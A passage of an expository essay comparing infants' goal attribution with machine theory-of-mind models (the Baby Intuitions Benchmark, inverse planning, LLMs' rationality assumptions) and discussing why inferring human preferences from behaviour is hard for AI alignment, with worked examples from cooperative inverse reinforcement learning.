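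| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key when no barrier blocks its goal | No difference (p = 0.85) |

Infants expected the agent to pursue the same object and to take an efficient path, as in the experiments by Woodward and by Gergely and colleagues. Across all six tasks, however, they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected endings than at the expected ones (p = 0.13). Running six tests also makes a chance finding more likely. Multiplying each p-value by six to correct for this leaves the efficiency result just under the usual 0.05 threshold, at 0.048, but raises the object result to 0.29. Both results agree with earlier studies and with a pilot, so they are probably real, but this experiment alone is much better evidence that infants expect efficient paths than that they expect the agent to pursue the same object.

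The other tasks may have been too hard or badly suited to infants. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared in only one ending, so infants may have looked longer because it was new. The key was also unfamiliar to infants, whereas earlier studies had used things they understood, such as a cloth they could pull to bring a toy closer. The 21 infants whose looking had dropped by half before the test looked longer when the agent fetched the key for no reason (7.1 versus 5.3 seconds). The other 27 showed the opposite pattern. Stojnic and colleagues noticed this difference only after seeing the data, so it needs testing again.

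The task with the inefficient agent gives some new evidence on whether infants stop making predictions about an agent that wastes effort. Infants' reactions to another detour by this agent and to a detour by the efficient one were not reliably different (p = 0.48), but the order of the tasks seemed to matter. Infants who had already met the efficient agent looked about equally long whichever path the inefficient one took (7.7 seconds for the detour and 7.3 for the direct path). Infants who met the inefficient agent first looked longer at its detour (11.1 versus 8.3 seconds). These infants may have needed an efficient agent for comparison before they could recognize an inefficient one.

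### What the machines learned

Stojnic and colleagues compared the infants with three neural networks, two that predicted the agent's next movement and one that predicted the next frame of the film. The researchers measured each network's surprise by its largest prediction error during the ending.

All three models had learned to predict the training films well, but when the two objects traded places, they predicted that the agent would go back to the same place. They did predict that an efficient agent would stay efficient, but they also predicted that an inefficient agent would stay inefficient, which is reasonable if past behavior is the only evidence. Infants tended, though not reliably, to expect the inefficient agent to become efficient, as if they assumed efficiency by default.

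The comparison shows that these films were not enough for these networks to learn such expectations. It doesn't rule out that a machine could learn them, since the infants had also had 11 months to watch people. The networks also succeeded at some of the things infants could do.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the assumptions in. Its model is a version of inverse planning that assumes every agent has a lasting preference among objects and a typical level of efficiency. The model learns each agent's preference and efficiency from the eight films.

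Suppose the observer begins by treating every possible strength of preference between a ball and a cone as equally likely. After an agent has chosen the ball in all $n$ films so far, the probability that it will choose the ball again is

$$P(\text{ball next} \mid n \text{ balls in a row}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After eight films, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent choosing the same object again. For an agent the observer has never seen, the probability of choosing that object is 0.5. The familiar agent's switch to the cone is therefore much more surprising than a new agent's choice of it, as the benchmark requires. The model learns an agent's efficiency in a similar way, by updating a probability distribution over the Boltzmann parameter $\beta$. It also removes any object the agent can't reach from the list of possible goals.

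The table shows how often each system rated the endings in the order the benchmark requires. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Best of the three early networks | Model with built-in assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Same object after the swap | 48.3% | 99.7% |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Unreachable objects | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| Efficient paths | 88.8% | 96.0% |
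| Efficient and inefficient agents | 73.8% | 96.6% |
| Using a key only when necessary | 79.9% | 98.5% |

This is strong evidence that the built-in assumptions are sufficient for the benchmark. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model a lot besides assumptions about agents. It received the positions of the objects directly rather than having to find them in video. The researchers also told it which movements were possible and how much effort each one took, and they used practice examples to tune how it turned surprise into a judgment.

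The scores also measure agreement with the benchmark's designers, not with infants. The model scored almost perfectly on the multi-agent task, but infants tended to look longer at the ending the designers didn't count as correct, so a machine that matched the infants exactly would score worse.

Later networks narrowed the gap. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, tested a newer kind of network that came closer to the infants' results but often relied on quirks of the training films. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built a network that did better than earlier ones in three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks and could learn that a preference belongs to a particular agent. The failures of the first three networks are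 therefore poor evidence about what networks in general can learn.

Even for this more successful network, the designers represented each scene as separate objects and the relations between them, so the network did not have to learn that the world contains objects. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming that agents act efficiently, but it helps the network learn that an agent wants an object and not a place.

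Recent systems build on models already trained on large collections of video and text, and researchers often test them on different problems. *IntentVLM (2026)*, for example, recognizes people's intentions in ordinary videos. One of its tests, IntentQA, pairs each video with a question about someone's intention and five possible answers. In one video, a boy's pointing makes a baby look in that direction, while in another, a girl points because of something a baby did.

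These scenes are much closer to real life than shapes on a grid. But a system that picks the right answer has only had to recognize a good explanation among five, and it may have learned from text which explanations usually go with pointing. The infant films test whether an observer forms an expectation without being given a question or a list of goals, so good results on one kind of test can't replace results on the other.

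### Assumptions absorbed from text

A language model learns about people from writing by and about them. It might therefore learn how people really make decisions, including their typical mistakes. It might also learn the simplified account people give of one another.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues compared several language models with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or flip a coin for $100. The coin flip is worth $50 on average, so a person who considered only averages would always take it, but many people prefer the certain $45. The models predicted that people would follow the averages more closely than they actually did. When the researchers asked the models to choose as a person would, the models' choices also followed the averages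 more closely than people's did.

The researchers then gave the models the same task as Jern and colleagues' participants, which was to judge what someone likes from what they choose. The models' judgments closely matched people's. They had apparently learned more about how people interpret one another's choices than about how people choose. One possible reason is that people often write about a decision to explain it, and explanations tend to make decisions sound sensible.

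This makes the error hard to catch. If developers asked human judges to check a language model's inferences about preferences, the judges would probably approve, because they expect people to be rational too. The developers would have to compare the model's predictions with what people actually do.

The language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, which could help or hurt. A more capable model may have learned more about the mistakes people make, but it is also better at working out what a perfectly rational person would do, and may be more likely to predict that people will do it.

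### Combining built-in and learned parts

A language model can suggest plausible goals for almost any scene, including goals that an inverse planner's designers left off its list. Some researchers therefore use a language model to propose goals and a planner to evaluate them.

In the corridor, for example, a language model could add the light switch two steps to the left as a third goal, with a prior probability of 10%, leaving 45% for each end. At $\beta = 1$, the observer gives the switch a probability of 18% when the agent arrives there. If the agent stops and presses it, the observer can raise that probability, which it couldn't do when it considered only the two ends.

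Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly*. A model that processes both pictures and text turns a scene into a formal description of the agent and its surroundings, and an inverse planner then calculates what the agent probably wants or believes. They report that the system matched people's judgments better than other leading models.

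The planner's assumption about rationality stays explicit in such a system, so a designer who thinks $\beta$ is too high can lower it. But the planner works from the language model's description of the situation. If that description omits the agent's real goal or misstates what the agent can do, the planner can reach the wrong conclusion even though its calculations are correct.

Another approach is to fix the structure of the explanation and learn the rest. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as a classroom or somewhere to eat. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences among the places and may wrongly believe some are closed.

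Their network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten earlier walks, and its beliefs from those walks together with five recent ones. For example, someone who used to visit a café every day but has stopped going may think it has closed. The part of the network that predicts where the pedestrian is heading receives only these estimates and the current walk so far. Because the estimates are separate, researchers can change one and see how the prediction changes. When they changed the belief estimate to indicate that a pedestrian thought a place was closed, the network became less likely to predict that the pedestrian was going there.

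Doering and colleagues compared this network with a hand-built inverse planner that included a model of how the pedestrians moved. Halfway through a walk, the network identified the right destination 36% of the time and the planner 35%. By the end, the network was right 56% of the time and the planner 93%, because the planner's built-in assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route let it rule out the other destinations. For pedestrians new to both, the planner was already ahead at the halfway point, 40% to 36%.

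Requiring the network to use explicit desires and beliefs did not make its predictions worse. The researchers also trained a similar network that learned to estimate desires and beliefs but could ignore them when it predicted the destination. When pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data, this second network was right 44% of the time at the end of the walk, compared with 52% for the first.

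The network was much better at learning desires than beliefs. It did not detect false beliefs well, though it did better than a system that assumed everything was open. Removing the part that estimated beliefs changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it seems to have predicted destinations mostly from what people usually like and which way they were walking. A system like this could predict behavior well and still be wrong about why someone avoided the café.

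The researchers also trained the network to reproduce the simulator's records of what each pedestrian wanted and believed. They don't claim that it could have worked out desires and beliefs from the walks alone. No one has such records for real pedestrians, so someone would have to write the labels, perhaps by asking people or by guessing from their behavior, and the network would learn whatever assumptions went into them.

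## How far goal attribution carries over to human preferences

Whether designers build assumptions about people into a machine or let it learn them, they need some reason to think that the assumptions are good ones. Infants seem to provide one. The argument for following their example has four premises:

1. People can tell what someone is after from very little behavior.
2. They manage this by making specific assumptions, such as the efficiency assumption.
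3. These assumptions are roughly true of human action.
4. Whatever works for inferring goals also works for inferring preferences.

If all four premises are true, a machine with the same assumptions should be able to learn what people want by watching them. They get harder to defend further down the list.

### Accuracy about real people

Infant experiments provide little evidence that people are good at inferring goals. Some show infants an animated circle jumping over a rectangle, but the circle doesn't want anything, so infants can't be right or wrong about its goal. Others use live actors, who follow a script that usually gives them one clear goal, so these experiments rarely test whether infants can infer goals that are harder to identify.

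People also use much more than the behavior they see to infer goals. Csibra and Gergely describe a friend who pours someone's coffee into a second cup, washes the first cup, pours the coffee back, washes the second cup and starts again. Every action is familiar, but the sequence makes no sense until the observer notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. An observer who didn't know that a cold cup takes heat from a drink could watch the whole sequence without working out the goal, and so could a machine with only the efficiency assumption.

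To measure accuracy, researchers need to watch people whose goals they already know, for example people they pay to reach a target. Reddy and colleagues knew where their Lunar Lander players were supposed to land, but the observer in that study was a program.

### What goal attribution is for

In Csibra and Gergely's account, goal attribution has two main functions. It helps people predict what someone is about to do, and it helps them learn new skills and the uses of new tools. They mention blame and cooperation as further functions but set them aside.

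Predicting an action often doesn't require knowing whether it is a mistake. Suppose an observer expects a friend to make coffee, but the friend reaches for a box of tea bags. She may have decided on tea, or she may think the box contains coffee. Either way, the observer can predict that she will pick up a tea bag. The difference matters only if the observer wants to help, because telling her what is in the box is useful only if she is wrong about it.

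Wrong predictions about coffee are also corrected within seconds, but a system's wrong conclusion that someone would be happier in a different job might go undetected for years, or forever.

Someone who watches a stranger use a coffee machine can learn what the machine does without knowing whether the stranger likes coffee or is making it for a guest. The observer adopts the goal as their own, which a helpful robot should not do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot that watches people get their morning coffee should not end up wanting coffee for itself. It should want them to have coffee, so it needs to know how much each of them values it.

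Infants also seem to trust the people they learn from, which makes sense for beginners. Gergely reports that all the infants in the head-touch experiment tried pressing the light box with a hand, and that this always worked. Those who copied the adult's odd method had already found this easier one. A machine that applied the same trust to everyone would look for good reasons behind people's mistakes.

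Goal attribution can still be useful for helping others. Toddlers used it when they opened the right box for a woman who was tugging at the wrong one. But they only had to work out which toy she wanted at that moment.

### Reaches, careers and habits

Csibra and Gergely stress that the assumptions behind goal attribution don't have to be true. They expect the efficiency assumption to work well because living things tend to save energy. This is a good reason to apply the assumption to reaching, since reaching takes physical effort, adults have done it many times, and they find out immediately whether they got the object.

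Choosing a career is different in all these respects. The main sacrifices aren't physical, most people try only a few careers, and it can take years to discover that one was a bad choice. People choose what to eat several times a day, but the effects on their health can take decades to appear. They also choose much of their food out of habit.

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people allow for habits when they predict what others will do. In their first experiment, 264 adults saw someone take the shortest route home from work either two or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips expected the person to take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

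People seem to miss shortcuts more often than observers expect. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which most participants overlooked half of the new shortcuts in a virtual maze after nine repetitions. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and the observers could see the shortcut on a map. But it suggests that people expect too much planning from others.

People do understand habits when something brings them to mind. After learning that the commuter had ignored the shortcut, about half the participants mentioned habit or routine. In another experiment, a man started a new job and learned that his office door would jam if he turned the knob counterclockwise. When the knobs in his home turned that way, participants leaned slightly toward predicting he would jam the door. They were more confident of this when he was in a hurry.

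Other participants learned that he had jammed the door and trapped a colleague inside. When his knobs at home turned counterclockwise, 32 of 41 people attributed his action to habit, and only one thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. An observer who assumed that every action serves a goal would have to take that last explanation seriously.

Habits make it harder to infer preferences from behavior because a habit can outlast the preference behind it. In an experiment by Adams, rats learned to press a lever for food, and Adams then paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats continued. Extensive training therefore made lever pressing a poorer indicator of whether the rats still wanted the food.

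Most models in earlier sections treat each choice as new evidence. Suppose people who like a certain sandwich are three times as likely to order it as people who don't. Ten orders then multiply the odds that someone likes it by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. But if they decided once and then kept ordering it out of habit, the odds should only triple. The habit is still some evidence, since people usually form habits by doing things that worked for them at the time.

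Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute habits too rarely, though their data can't confirm it. They add that researchers have largely neglected children's understanding of habits. Children might find habits easy to understand, because a habit doesn't depend on what the person believes. But young children also have trouble predicting that someone will do something the child knows is a bad idea, which might make habits hard for them to understand.

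One way to keep the efficiency assumption is to count the effort of thinking as well as the effort of acting. Habits can then be efficient because they reduce planning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach, known as *resource rationality*, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. An observer who assumes it would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. The model with planners that stop searching partway, from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), takes a similar approach.

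Assuming that people are resource-rational rules out someone who is trying to fail, but it doesn't specify what a person's limits are. Someone who never compares pension plans may be saving effort, or may not care much about having money in old age. Either would explain the behavior, but the person would need different help in each case.

### From goals to preferences

Suppose an observer has watched a woman choose lunch often enough to know that she prefers cheeseburgers to salads. The burgers may still be bad for her, and she may believe that eating meat is wrong.

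Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a method happens to measure, preferences about one's own welfare, and preferences that take everything into account, including morality. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether such a model would be good overall.

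The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that even ideal data would leave a gap between behavior and preferences. Like Armstrong and Mindermann after him, he imagined an observer with a table of what a person would do in every situation. He thought almost nobody had made progress on the general problem of using such a table to find even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

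Christiano argues that a machine can copy the table if it only has to perform as well as the person. To do better, it needs a model of the person's mistakes so that it can leave them out. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." More accurate predictions can't supply that model, because even a perfect prediction reproduces the mistakes.

The toddlers who opened the right box for the woman did allow for her mistake, but they could tell she was tugging at the wrong box because they had seen where the toy was. Observers rarely have such clear evidence that someone has chosen the wrong career.

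Christiano accepts that the approach works in narrow domains where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is close enough. He thinks it could help a machine drive from one place to another, but probably not design a city or run a company.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that there may be no settled preference to find, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values. On their account, people first evaluate the options by several standards, then weigh the standards against each other if they can, and then decide.

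Sometimes weighing the options doesn't produce a ranking. In one of their examples, a person has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, but that doesn't mean she values them equally. If she did, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, but it might leave her just as torn. A reward function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

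Preferences also change. People get used to what is available to them, and they sometimes change their tastes on purpose, for example by practicing an art to appreciate it better. A system that is meant to satisfy someone's current preferences may change them.

There is still a good case for preference-based methods, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of it. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort. A reward function can represent those tradeoffs, and errors do limited damage if the system handles only such tasks. For people who are misinformed, a system could aim at what they would prefer if they knew more. That wouldn't help with someone whose values have changed, since neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

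Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer general-purpose assistants to follow the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, lets the user's values develop without steering them, and may refuse to harm others. They accept that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Someone also has to decide what counts as good assistance.

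They point out that developers already collect evidence about this when they ask raters which of two answers is more helpful. The raters are applying a standard, not saying what they want for themselves. This seems right, but a rater biased toward long answers will misapply the standard, so developers still need a model of people's mistakes.

### Teaching and asking

People can also show or tell a machine what they want, much as adults teach infants. An infant who has never seen anyone make coffee can't easily tell whether leaning forward or humming is part of the procedure. Csibra and Gergely think reasoning about efficiency can separate the necessary steps from the rest, but only if the observer can see how the steps produce the result. They suggest that human teaching evolved for cases where the observer can't see this.

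In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely argues that a robot that learns by watching people needs principles for deciding what to copy, as well as the ability to copy actions. For example, when three- to six-year-olds tried to copy an adult who touched his left ear with his right hand, they nearly always touched the correct ear but often used the nearer hand. They kept the adult's goal but found an easier way to reach it.

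Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include teaching in a model they call *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn.

In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples.

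But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that she wants staples and make 90 more, for a combined total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 now and gains about 4 later. Making one of each is better than making two staples whenever

$$92(1-\theta) < 51,$$

which means whenever $\theta$ is above about 0.446. By the same reasoning, it is better than making two paperclips whenever $\theta$ is below about 0.554. Without a robot to teach, she would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

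Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who showed a robot around a map. A person who took the best route for herself went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while a person who was teaching visited other valuable areas as well. The robot did better after the teaching demonstration. An observer who expected efficient movement would have seen the extra visits as an unnecessary detour.

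In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game and found the same kind of teaching. Their method also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

A robot can go wrong if it expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, people who are just walking somewhere use both equally often, while people who are teaching always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

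Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone use the pavement. If it expects ordinary behavior, it lowers that probability to 1/3. If it expects teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even though the person may not have been thinking about grass.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that wrongly expects a person to teach it does at least as badly as one that wrongly expects ordinary behavior. They reason that teaching a robot that expects ordinary behavior should give at least as high a payoff as not teaching it, and that when the person isn't teaching, this robot does at least as well as any other.

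They also tested this with records of 60 people moving through a grid, where each of three colors of tile was either safe or took away points. Some people knew that a learner would see their path and that their own pay would also depend on the learner's score. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could check what a robot inferred from each path.

As expected, the robot programmed to treat people's actions as teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it had no advantage even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suspect this is because people vary in how much they teach, but estimating this separately for each person made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about their rewards, which supports Christiano's doubts about relying on accurate prediction.

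In all these games, the person knows the reward function from the start. The woman deciding whether to emigrate has no such function to teach, and if a machine asks which option she prefers, she may make up her mind only as she answers. Asking her why she is torn would help more, because her reasons could guide the machine when she faces a new choice, while a record of what she picked last time might not.
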